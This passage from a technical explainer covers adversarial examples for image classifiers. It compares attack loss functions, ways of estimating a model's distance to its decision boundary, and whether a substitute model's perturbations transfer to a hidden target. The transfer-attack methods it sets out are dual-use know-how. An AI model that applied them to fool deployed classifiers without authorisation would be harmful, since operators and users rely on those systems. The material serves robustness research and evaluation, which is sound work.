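$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

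The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second rewards progress towards class $t$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If any wrong class will do, as when measuring boundary distance, the loss becomes $\max(m(x'),-\kappa)$.

They compared the seven functions on 1,000 handwritten-digit cases. When the target was the easiest wrong class, the logit margin always succeeded, with a mean L2 distance of 1.94. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its mean distance was 2.46, so it would have overstated the boundary distance by at least a quarter. The difference between the two probabilities, without a logarithm, succeeded in only 80% of cases, with a mean distance of 4.55 in those cases.

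Carlini and Wagner explain that no single value of $c$ suits the probability-based losses throughout the search. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the logit of the new class rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. For one of the losses that did badly, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary, and the search overshoots.

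The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the search should go. The software documentation *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) states explicitly that the second term stops rewarding further progress once $z_t$ exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$, the result lies just across the boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a slight further change may undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa=0$ against networks whose weights they had, and recommended larger values for perturbations meant to transfer to another model.

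The two-pixel substitute's logit gap is 2.5 and its gradient has length 5, so with $\kappa=0$ the search stops at a distance of 0.5. With $\kappa=1$, it continues until the wrong class leads by 1, at a distance of $3.5/5=0.7$. The target's prediction changes at a distance of 0.625 in this direction, so only the longer perturbation fools it. A positive $\kappa$ can therefore help an attacker, but it overstates the substitute's boundary distance, which should be measured with $\kappa=0$.

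A hidden model does not return the logits that this loss needs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, therefore used log-probabilities instead:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\log p_y(x')-\max_{i\neq y}\log p_i(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

They found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives almost all the probability to one class. The logarithm reduces this dominance without changing the order of the classes. By the identity above, their loss equals the logit version at every input, with the same gradient and the same meaning for $\kappa$.

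To estimate one entry of the gradient, ZOO shifts one pixel value up and down by 0.0001 and compares the two losses. A full gradient for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries, so the attack updates only a few pixel values at a time. Even these few entries would be difficult to estimate from rounded scores. If a two-class target gives the correct class 0.90 and the log-margin changes by 1 per unit of pixel value, the two queries return probabilities that differ by about 0.00002. Rounding to four decimals would usually hide this difference. With a substitute, one backward pass gives the substitute's whole gradient exactly.

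### How other losses choose a direction

Several other losses are common. In this table, a larger value means the search has made more progress, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits.

| Loss | Formula | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_y$ | Can grow without any other class overtaking |
| Margin | $\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$ | Follows only the current runner-up |
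| DLR (difference of logits ratio) | $(\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y)/(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})$ | Needs at least three classes |
| Probability margin | $\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y$ | Nearly flat where the network is confident |
| Per-class margins | $z_j-z_y$, separately for each $j\neq y$ | Needs one search per wrong class |

The gradient of cross-entropy is $\sum_{i\neq y}p_i(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_y)$. With two classes, it differs from the gradient of the margin loss only in length. With more classes, it is a sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, and following it may not lead across any boundary.

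Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct a case where cross-entropy makes the wrong choice. With ten classes, suppose that two perturbations of equal size lead to these probabilities:

| | Correct class | Second class | Each of the other eight | Cross-entropy | Log-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
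| Perturbation B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.04 |

Perturbation A has the higher cross-entropy, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy selects it, even though the network still classifies the image correctly. Perturbation B has a negative log-margin, which means it has crossed the boundary. A search that relied on cross-entropy here could overestimate the distance to the boundary.

The ordinary margin loss can also send the search in the wrong direction, because it targets whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) give an example with three classes and a single number as input. Within the permitted range, decreasing the input changes the prediction to class 2, while increasing it raises class 1's score but never enough to change the prediction. From half of all starting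 points, the search moves towards class 1 and gets stuck at the edge of the range. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while two searches, one aimed at each wrong class, always succeed.

Gowal and colleagues then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When a successful perturbation existed, a search using the ordinary margin loss with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was within reach. They prove that per-class searches always find the best perturbation if the model is linear, the set of permitted inputs is convex and there is at least one start per wrong class. Robey and colleagues show that for any network, maximising the per-class margins exactly is equivalent to looking for a misclassification. If the largest margin is not positive, no adversarial example exists within the limit. However,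 gradient methods are not guaranteed to find that maximum in a deep network, so a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the margin but not the DLR loss, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the DLR fraction equally. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the loss is $-2.42/3.81$, or about $-0.64$, and it keeps that value if the logits are rescaled. DLR is still not a distance, because it doesn't measure how quickly the logits change when the image does.

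The choice of loss matters more for some networks than for others. In 2024, Xie and colleagues attacked 29 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, under a fixed L-infinity limit. On one ImageNet defence, a standard gradient attack using cross-entropy left 67.55% of images correctly classified, compared with 61.05% using DLR, 59.79% using the margin loss and 59.20% using the probability margin. On another, the four losses gave accuracies between 57.97% and 59.80%. The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy on all 29 networks, by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points.

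This result appears to contradict Carlini and Wagner's, in which the probability margin often failed. The likely reason is that Xie and colleagues' attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient still produces a full step. Carlini and Wagner's search weighs the gradient against the size of the perturbation, so the gradient's magnitude matters. The probability margin may therefore be the best choice for testing a fixed limit but a poor one for finding the distance itself with a penalty constant.

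### Why a margin is not a distance

Moraffah and Liu describe their log-margin loss as measuring how far samples are from the boundary, but the loss and the distance are only guaranteed to agree on the boundary itself, where both are zero. An image with a log-margin of 0.1 can be further from the boundary than one with a log-margin of 2.42 if the network's outputs change more slowly around it, so calculating the distance also requires the rate of change.

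Let $g_j(x)=z_y(x)-z_j(x)$ be the lead of the correct class over class $j$. For a small perturbation $r$,

$$g_j(x+r)\approx g_j(x)+\nabla g_j(x)\cdot r.$$

To reach the boundary, the perturbation must reduce the lead to zero, so $\nabla g_j(x)\cdot r=-g_j(x)$. For a given size of $r$, the product on the left can be no larger in magnitude than $\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_*\,\|r\|$, where the star marks the dual norm. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of the absolute entries. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary of the linear approximation therefore has size

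$$\hat D_j(x)=\frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_*},$$

and the estimate of the boundary distance is the smallest $\hat D_j$ over all wrong classes. For the two-pixel target, this gives the exact distances found earlier, $3/5$ in L2 and $3/7$ in L-infinity.

For a network with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the log-margin is $\log(0.90/0.08)=2.42$. If the gradient of the log-margin has an L2 norm of 4.84, the estimated distance to the runner-up's boundary is $2.42/4.84=0.5$. Halving all the logits changes the probabilities to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so the network looks much less confident. The log-margin falls to 1.21 and the gradient norm to 2.42, but their ratio remains 0.5. The boundary doesn't move because halving the logits preserves their order at every input.

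Log-margins from two networks are therefore not comparable as distances, even on the same image. For the same reason, the distance estimate does not change if a service divides its logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to make the probabilities less extreme.

The estimate must take the minimum over all wrong classes because the runner-up's boundary may not be the nearest. Suppose the correct class leads class 1 by 1.0 and class 2 by 1.2, and these margins have gradient norms of 1 and 3. Class 1 is the runner-up, but its estimated boundary distance is 1.0, compared with 0.4 for class 2.

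On a curved boundary, the estimate can be too large or too small. Suppose the lead at distance $t$ along the steepest path is $3-2t-t^2$. It starts at 3 and initially falls at a rate of 2, so the estimate is 1.5, although the lead reaches zero at $t=1$. If the lead is $3-4t+t^2$ instead, the estimate is 0.75 and the boundary is again at $t=1$. Dividing the lead by the rate at which it falls along a chosen direction gives a similar estimate of the distance to the boundary in that direction, so the margin can serve as a differentiable stand-in for that distance.

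### Searching for the substitute's boundary

DeepFool repeats the first-order estimate from each new point until the prediction changes. In the second curved example, it steps to 0.75, then to 0.975, and approaches 1. In the first, it jumps straight to 1.5, where the prediction has changed, and stops. A binary search back towards the original image would reduce the distance to 1, but would not correct a poor choice of direction. According to *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023), DeepFool typically needs about three steps, each with a forward and a backward pass for every class.

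Carlini and Wagner's search is slower because it keeps trying to shrink the perturbation after crossing the boundary. It works as follows.

1. Choose a value of $c$ and run gradient descent on $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta)$, with $\kappa=0$.
2. If the result has crossed the boundary, record its size and reduce $c$, so that the size of the perturbation counts for more. If it has not, increase $c$.
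3. Repeat by binary search on $c$, and return the smallest perturbation that crossed.

When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ per image and ran 10,000 descent steps for each. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best over all values of $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The descent can also settle in a local minimum, so they suggest starting from several random points near the image.

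They also keep each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as $(\tanh w+1)/2$ and searching over $w$. After the search they round each pixel to one of 256 levels, and if rounding undoes the misclassification, they adjust pixels one at a time until the image is misclassified again. Brau and colleagues drop both the range limit and the rounding, so the smallest perturbation can only shrink or stay the same. A comparison between a substitute's distance and a target's should therefore apply the same restrictions to both.

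Other methods avoid the search over $c$. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) follows the gradient of the training loss and then projects the perturbation onto a sphere around the original image. If the projected point is misclassified, DDN shrinks the sphere; otherwise it enlarges it. The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack by Pintor and colleagues extends this approach to other norms, including L-infinity. FMN uses the logit margin as its loss. Until it first crosses the boundary, it sets the radius with the first-order estimate.

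The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) by Croce and Hein builds on DeepFool's linear approximation but pulls each step towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back and continues, so the perturbation can keep shrinking. In Xie and colleagues' tests on ten CIFAR-10 networks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, FAB left accuracy 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points higher than their own attack based on the probability margin. FAB therefore missed an existing perturbation within the limit for at least that share of images.

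Brau and colleagues chose a simpler search that they could analyse. They compute the gradient of $g_j$ once, at the original image, and follow a straight ray in the direction that reduces $g_j$ fastest. They then find where $g_j$ reaches zero on the ray, by bisection or Newton's method. One version does this for every wrong class and keeps the shortest distance, while a faster version uses one ray and the ordinary margin. Bisection was more reliable, probably because Newton's method can converge to a zero farther along the ray.

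They compared the searches on images that the networks classified correctly and that lay fairly close to the boundary. For reference, they took the smallest perturbation found by DeepFool, DDN or a penalty search similar to Carlini and Wagner's. These were the mean L2 distances:

| Search | Evaluations per image | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ray, by bisection | 17 | 1.645 | 0.508 |
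| One ray per wrong class, by bisection | 17 per class | 1.467 | 0.483 |
| DeepFool | 2 to 3 per class | 1.526 | 0.346 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.287 | 0.338 |
| Penalty search | about 30,000 to 51,000 | 1.198 | 0.289 |
| Reference | – | 1.172 | 0.283 |

DeepFool's mean distance is 30% above the reference for digits and 22% above it for CIFAR-10. The penalty search comes within about 2% but needs tens of thousands of evaluations. For CIFAR-10, the rays overstate the distance by 71% or more, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is often a poor guide to the nearest boundary. For a few images, DeepFool or DDN found a smaller perturbation than even the most compute-intensive search did.

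DeepFool looked much worse in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments. Its mean distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.85, compared with 0.17 for their own search. On ImageNet, the distances were 0.91 and 0.32. Carlini and Wagner used different networks from Brau and colleagues, who also excluded images far from the boundary, where the linear approximation is likely to be less accurate. A correction factor for DeepFool measured on one network may therefore be wrong for another.

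An attack's results also depend on its implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with the same limit on the number of passes through the network. Very few attacks outperformed the rest, and bugs kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all. The owner of a substitute can run as many searches as they like, so it is sensible to use several methods and keep the smallest perturbation, as Brau and colleagues did for their reference.

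### Upper and lower bounds

When they succeed, DeepFool, the penalty search, DDN, FMN, FAB and the rays each produce a perturbed image that the substitute misclassifies, which one forward pass can confirm. The distance to that image is an upper bound on the distance to the substitute's boundary. The unrepeated first-order estimate produces no such image, so it is not a bound. If a search fails, the boundary may still be close.

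A lower bound requires proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction. The first-order formula can give a lower bound if we replace the gradient norm at the image with the largest gradient norm anywhere nearby. Suppose the log-margin is 2.42 and its gradient norm never exceeds 6.05 within a distance of 0.4 from the image. The log-margin can then fall by at most $6.05\times0.4=2.42$, so no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can change the prediction. The largest gradient norm is hard to find because a deep network can have a steep region that a search misses.

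Exact verification avoids this problem but scales badly. It is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Other verifiers compute guaranteed ranges for the values inside the network. Their lower bounds on the boundary distance are valid but can be far too low, and many of these verifiers are practical only for small networks. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, does scale, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the substitute it was built from.

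CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, estimates the largest gradient by sampling points around the image. A sample can miss the steepest point, which makes the lower bound too high. Brau and colleagues found that CLEVER's bound exceeded their reference distance for between 32% and 67% of images, depending on the dataset. But they ran it with only 20 gradient evaluations per class, compared with a recommended 512,000 in total, so the test is weak evidence of how CLEVER performs when used as intended.

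For their own rays, Brau and colleagues prove a bound on both sides. If $t(x)$ is the distance found along the ray and $D(x)$ is the true L2 distance, then for images close enough to the boundary,

$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho}<D(x)\le t(x).$$

The factor $\rho$ can be any number greater than $\sqrt2$ and at most 2, and smaller values generally hold over a narrower region. The proof assumes that the classifier is smooth and that its gradient is never zero on the boundary. When the image is close to such a boundary, the gradient there points almost straight at the nearest boundary point, so the ray cannot be much longer than the shortest path.

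With $\rho\approx1.461$, a ray of length 0.1 would place the true distance between about 0.068 and 0.1. These bounds hold only for points close enough to the boundary. The width of the valid region depends on the smallest gradient and the greatest curvature near the boundary, which nobody can compute for a practical network. Brau and colleagues used test images to estimate a width of 0.13 for CIFAR-10. Only 852 of the 10,000 test images lay that close to the boundary.

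They checked the estimated region by running four attacks limited to perturbations of size $t(x)/\rho$. If the bound held, none should have succeeded inside the region. None did on handwritten digits or traffic signs, but the attacks succeeded on a few images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The theorem still holds, but the lower bound is not guaranteed when the region is estimated.

All these bounds apply only to the substitute. In the two-pixel example, the substitute's upper and lower bounds both equal its exact distance, 0.5, but the target's distance is 0.6. More computation would not reduce this error, which depends on how similar the two models are, particularly on the angle between their gradients at the same image (their gradient alignment).

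## When a substitute's distance carries over to the target

A distance measured on a substitute can support three claims about the target. The value claim is that the target's boundary distance is about the same, which a buyer needs to know how much disturbance a product withstands. The ranking claim is that images closer to the substitute's boundary are also closer to the target's. A privacy auditor looking for the images furthest from the boundary needs only this claim. An attacker needs the direction claim, which is that the shortest path to the substitute's boundary also crosses the target's boundary if extended far enough.

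Any one of these claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose the target's prediction changes when the second pixel of a two-pixel image becomes brighter than 0.9, and the substitute's prediction changes when the first pixel does. The substitute's shortest path brightens only the first pixel, so it never crosses the target's boundary. For the images A = (0.42, 0.40) and B = (0.40, 0.42), the substitute's distances are close to the target's but in the wrong order. For C = (0.7, 0.5) and D = (0.6, 0.3), they are in the right order but half as large as the target's.

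If the substitute's boundary moves to $x_1=0.5$ and the target's to the line $4x_1+3x_2=4$, brightening the first pixel enough takes both E = (0.4, 0.1) and F = (0.3, 0.8) across both boundaries. But the substitute's distances for these points are far from the target's and in the wrong order.

| Claim that holds | Image | Substitute's L2 distance | Target's L2 distance | Transfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
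| Value | A | 0.48 | 0.50 | infinite |
| | B | 0.50 | 0.48 | infinite |
| Ranking | C | 0.20 | 0.40 | infinite |
| | D | 0.30 | 0.60 | infinite |
| Direction | E | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.525 |
| | F | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Exact values would guarantee the ranking too. Approximate values do not, because many images may lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary.

### Direction and gradient alignment

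How far the substitute's direction must be followed depends mainly on gradient alignment. Let $m_T$ be the target's log-margin and $u_S$ the unit vector along which the substitute's log-margin falls fastest. Let $A$ be the cosine of the angle between the two log-margins' gradients at $x$. To first order, moving a distance $\lambda$ along $u_S$ changes the target's log-margin to

$$m_T(x+\lambda u_S)\approx m_T(x)-\lambda A\,\|\nabla m_T(x)\|.$$

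For positive $A$, this reaches zero at $\lambda=m_T(x)/(A\|\nabla m_T(x)\|)$. Without the factor $A$, that expression is the first-order estimate of the target's own boundary distance, so

$$D_{u_S}(T,x)\approx\frac{D(T,x)}{A}.$$

If the target's log-margin is 2 and its gradient has length 4, its boundary distance is 0.5. With an alignment of 0.25, each unit of movement along the substitute's direction lowers the log-margin by 1 instead of 4, so the transfer distance is $0.5/0.25=2.0$. In the first section's two-pixel example, the weight vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ have an alignment of 0.96, so the transfer distance is $0.6/0.96=0.625$, the same value found there.

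An alignment of 0.25 is an angle of about 75 degrees, which is far better than a random direction would give. In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026. With that cosine, the formula would give a transfer distance of nearly 200.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same relation for the loss. For a small L2 perturbation of fixed size, the alignment is the increase in the target's loss along the substitute's gradient divided by the increase along the target's own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues had used the linear version a year earlier, in a proof about perturbations along a fixed direction.

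For L-infinity distances, the best small perturbation on the substitute shifts every pixel by the same amount, with signs taken from the substitute's gradient $g_S$. Its effect on the target, as a fraction of the largest effect a perturbation of that size can have, is $\mathrm{sgn}(g_S)\cdot g_T/\|g_T\|_1$. This ratio replaces the cosine. The weights $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ have the same signs, so the ratio is 1 and the substitute's best L-infinity direction is also the target's. The substitute's L-infinity distance is still wrong, at 0.36 instead of the target's 0.43.

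With more than two classes, the alignment should be computed from log-margin gradients rather than cross-entropy gradients. The first wrong class to match the correct class's score on the target may also differ from the substitute's runner-up.

### Where the alignment formula fails

If the alignment is zero, moving along the substitute's direction has no first-order effect on the target's log-margin. If it is negative, the log-margin initially rises. A linear target's prediction then never changes, however far one moves, but the direction may still cross a curved boundary.

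*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) describes how a boundary's curvature changes the distance to it along a fixed direction. A boundary that bends around the image is closer in that direction than a flat one, and a boundary that bends away is farther. Three cases show how large the effect can be, each with an image 0.5 from the boundary. The boundary is a straight line in the first case and a circle of radius 1 with the image inside in the second. In the third, the image is outside a circle of the same radius, and the wrong class occupies the inside. In all three, the target's gradient is assumed to point along the shortest path to the boundary.

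| Alignment | Straight boundary | Boundary bends around the image | Boundary bends away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.75 | never crosses |
| 0 | never crosses | 0.87 | never crosses |
| −0.25 | never crosses | 1.0 | never crosses |

The formula gives the figures for the straight boundary. It is roughly right for the circles when the alignment is high, but useless when the alignment is low. If the boundary bends away, every direction with an alignment below 0.745 misses the circle.

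*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) measures curvature by fitting the largest ball it can against the boundary from one side. The curvature is the inverse of the ball's radius where the fit is tightest, so both circles have curvature 1. The formula is therefore most reliable when the path to the boundary is short compared with that radius. Real networks do not always meet this condition. For example, the rays of Brau and colleagues greatly overstated distances on CIFAR-10 although their alignment was exactly 1.

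The formula also requires the target to have a nonzero gradient. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so its alignment with a substitute is undefined. Demontis and colleagues nevertheless found that perturbations computed on other models often made random forests misclassify inputs. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. A perturbation raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output.

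Later work still uses alignment to measure transfer, usually with added conditions. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates an upper bound on transfer that Yang and colleagues proved in 2021. The bound combines gradient similarity with limits on the gradients' size and rate of change, and it applies only to small perturbations. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on image filters, uses the squared cosine. Squaring removes the sign, so alignments of 0.25 and −0.25 both become 0.0625, although the first direction lowers the target's log-margin and the second raises it. The squared cosine therefore cannot replace $A$ in the formula.

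### Substitute complexity and loss variance

An attacker usually cannot measure alignment, because that requires the target's gradient. Demontis and colleagues therefore looked for properties of substitutes that tend to go with good alignment. They trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and another 5,900 for the substitute, and did not query the target. The substitutes were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, and small neural networks. They trained a low-complexity version of each, with strong regularisation to keep it smooth, and a high-complexity version with little or no regularisation.

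In ten repetitions of a 2018 experiment on digits, perturbations from low-complexity substitutes fooled the targets more often than those from high-complexity substitutes. The difference was statistically significant for every learning algorithm, and the results were similar when the substitutes had only a fifth of the training data. A second experiment, on Android malware with 5,000 yes-or-no features per program, showed the same pattern. In the digit experiment, pairs of models with better-aligned gradients also had more similar perturbations, and attacks lost less of their effect when transferred between them.

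Low complexity had the opposite effect on the targets. Within each learning algorithm, the smoother model had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool. This relationship does not hold across algorithms, since the high-complexity logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. A model with large gradients may also have large margins, so its first-order distance need not be small.

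These results suggest that the substitute that gives the best perturbation direction may give a poor estimate of the distance. Fooling a smooth substitute took larger perturbations than fooling a complex one, so if the target is complex, a smooth substitute's distance will tend to be too large, even when its direction is good. Demontis and colleagues did not test this directly, because they mostly measured how often perturbations of a fixed size succeeded.

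They also measured how much a substitute's loss at a given perturbed image changes when one retrains it on a new sample of data. Writing $\hat\ell$ for that loss and averaging over training sets, the variance is

$$V=\mathbb E[\hat\ell^{\,2}]-\mathbb E[\hat\ell]^2.$$

One study estimated the variance of substitute models from ten training sets. When variance is high, the best perturbation for one substitute may be an accident of its training data, and attacks from high-variance substitutes did transfer less well on the digits. Someone estimating distances could retrain the substitute on different training sets and compare the distances, without access to the target. A wide spread would suggest that the estimate is unreliable, but a narrow one would not prove it right, because all the substitutes could share the same error.

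### Value and the gap between log-margins

The substitute's own distance doesn't appear in the alignment formula at all. For that distance to be close to the target's, it is enough that the two log-margins are close near $x$ and that the substitute's log-margin falls steeply around its boundary. Suppose both models classify $x$ correctly and, throughout a region around it,

$$|m_S(x')-m_T(x')|\le\gamma.$$

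Wherever the substitute's log-margin is above $\gamma$, the target's is positive and its prediction is still correct. Wherever the substitute's is $-\gamma$ or lower, the target's is at most zero, so the point lies on or beyond the target's boundary. Let $D_c$ be the smallest distance from $x$ at which the substitute's log-margin falls to $c$. Then

$$D_{\gamma}\le D(T,x)\le D_{-\gamma}.$$

Setting $\kappa=\gamma$ in Carlini and Wagner's search gives an estimate of the upper end. The lower end is harder to establish because a search may miss the nearest point where the log-margin falls to $\gamma$.

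A minimum slope turns this range into a bound on the error. Suppose that from any point where the substitute's log-margin lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, some path lowers it by at least $s$ per unit of distance. Going from $\gamma$ to 0 then takes at most $\gamma/s$, and so does going from 0 to $-\gamma$. It follows that

$$|D(S,x)-D(T,x)|\le\frac{\gamma}{s},$$

provided that both conditions hold out to a distance of $D(S,x)+\gamma/s$ from $x$. For example, if the log-margins differ by at most 0.4 and the slope is at least 2, the distances differ by at most 0.2. A substitute's distance of 0.5 then places the target's between 0.3 and 0.7.

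If the same bound holds for two images and their distances on the substitute differ by more than 0.4, the image farther from the substitute's boundary is also farther from the target's. For example, this order is guaranteed for distances of 0.5 and 1.0 but not for 0.5 and 0.8.

The bound can be very loose. In the two-pixel example, the log-margins differ by 0.5 at the image but by as much as 1.68 within a distance of 0.84 of it, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Since the substitute's slope is 5, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.34, while the actual error is 0.1. The gap also depends on the scale of the logits, although the boundary does not. A large gap alone is therefore not evidence that the estimated distance is wrong, and one should rescale the substitute's log-margin to match the target's before comparing them.

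The slope depends only on the substitute, so the substitute's owner can study it. Estimating $\gamma$ requires scores from the target, and a sample of points may miss the largest gap. With label-only access, $\gamma$ cannot be measured directly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses a similar quantity, the largest difference between the two models' losses in a ball around a perturbed image, which is also hard to measure because the target is unknown.

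### A bound from probabilities

A target's scores can also give a bound on the gap through the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. By Pinsker's inequality, each class's probability differs between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, so the probability margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2K}$.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, apply this to attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. They compare hidden classifiers with a hypothetical ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what the image really contains. If the ideal classifier favours the intended class by a probability margin of 0.5, every hidden classifier with $K<0.125$ at that image also predicts that class. If $K$ averages at most 0.05 across hidden classifiers, at least 60% of them predict it, because Markov's inequality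 gives $1-2(0.05)/0.5^2=0.6$. This guarantee can't be calculated for a real attack because nobody can observe the ideal classifier.

The inequality becomes more useful if a substitute replaces the ideal classifier. Suppose $K$ is at most 0.02 everywhere near the image, so the probability margins differ by at most 0.2. The target's margin is zero on its own boundary, so the substitute's margin there is at most 0.2. With two classes, this limits the substitute's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and its log-margin to 0.41. With a slope of 2, the distances again differ by at most about 0.2.

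Jiang and colleagues require the divergence to be small only at the finished adversarial image. That is enough to show that the target's boundary is no further away than that image, but a lower bound on the distance also requires a small divergence at every closer point.

### Perturbations that two classifiers must share

We can prove that two classifiers share some perturbations even if we know nothing about their gradients or margins. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator turns vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution into images. Smooth means that a small change to the vector causes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, moving the vector by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$.

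Let the target and substitute disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of these images, and let no class make up more than $\tfrac12-\delta$ of the target's predictions. For at least the following share of images, a single perturbation of size $\eta$ or less changes both predictions:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}-2\delta.$$

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that if a set contains at least half of all random vectors, nearly every other vector lies close to it. For a given class, Fawzi and colleagues apply this to the set of vectors whose images neither classifier puts in that class. The assumption on class sizes ensures that this set contains at least half of the vectors. Most vectors in the class are therefore close to one in the set, and moving there changes both predictions. The $2\delta$ allows for images on which the classifiers already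 disagreed.

The disagreement $\delta$ is one minus the substitute's fidelity on generated images. For $\eta=2L$, the guarantee covers 83% of images at 100% fidelity and 73% at 95% fidelity. Whether a perturbation of $2L$ counts as small depends on the generator.

The theorem shows that both classifiers' boundary distances are below $\eta$ for these images, but one distance could still be a hundredth of the other, and sorting the images by distance could give unrelated orders for the two classifiers. The theorem also doesn't relate the shared perturbation to the substitute's smallest one, so an attacker who follows the substitute's shortest path to the boundary might never find the shared perturbation.

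The numerical limits are also far above measured distances. Fawzi and colleagues calculated a related bound that applies to one classifier at a time and omits the $2\delta$ term. For photographs of house numbers, it limited the 25th percentile of boundary distance to 36% of a typical image's norm, while the measured values for three networks were between 0.39% and 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 10%, while the measured values were about 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for one trained to resist perturbations. The gap may be partly due to the assumption of a smooth generator, since the estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative.

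### Accurate classifiers whose perturbations do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues tested the stronger hypothesis that if two models are accurate and both have small adversarial perturbations, then perturbations made on one should fool the other. They first proved a result for a perturbation that needs no substitute. It shifts an image in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other class. The result covers any two-class model that computes features of the image and then classifies them linearly. Such a model misclassifies at least some of the perturbed images if its final weights point sufficiently along the difference between the class averages and its features largely preserve the direction of the perturbation.

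In 2017, they applied this perturbation, with an L2 norm of 4, to handwritten 3s and 7s. The alignment here is between a model's final weights and the difference between the class averages of its features.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on perturbed digits | Alignment | Features preserve the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
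| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The convolutional network had the highest alignment but was the hardest to fool. Its alignment was measured in feature space, and its features did not preserve the perturbation's direction in the original image. Good alignment in feature space therefore cannot replace alignment of the input gradients.

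They then altered the digits to create a case where transfer fails. On the original 3s and 7s, perturbations computed for a linear model and a quadratic model had transferred more than 60% of the time. After the change, every 3 has one positive and one negative value at two central pixels, while every 7 has two values of the same sign. The class can't be determined from either pixel alone, so the linear model cannot use this pattern. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the class perfectly.

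Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. An ordinary gradient perturbation fooled the linear model, while changing signs at the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, and fooling both models at once required combining the two perturbations.

This counterexample shows that the hypothesis does not hold in general, even for models trained on the same data with access to the same pixels. The linear model's ranking could also fail to carry over. If the pattern had equal strength in every image and the quadratic model relied on nothing else, the quadratic model's boundary distances would all be about the same, and the linear model's ranking would carry no information about them. The two models' distances could still match on average if the pattern happened to have the right strength.

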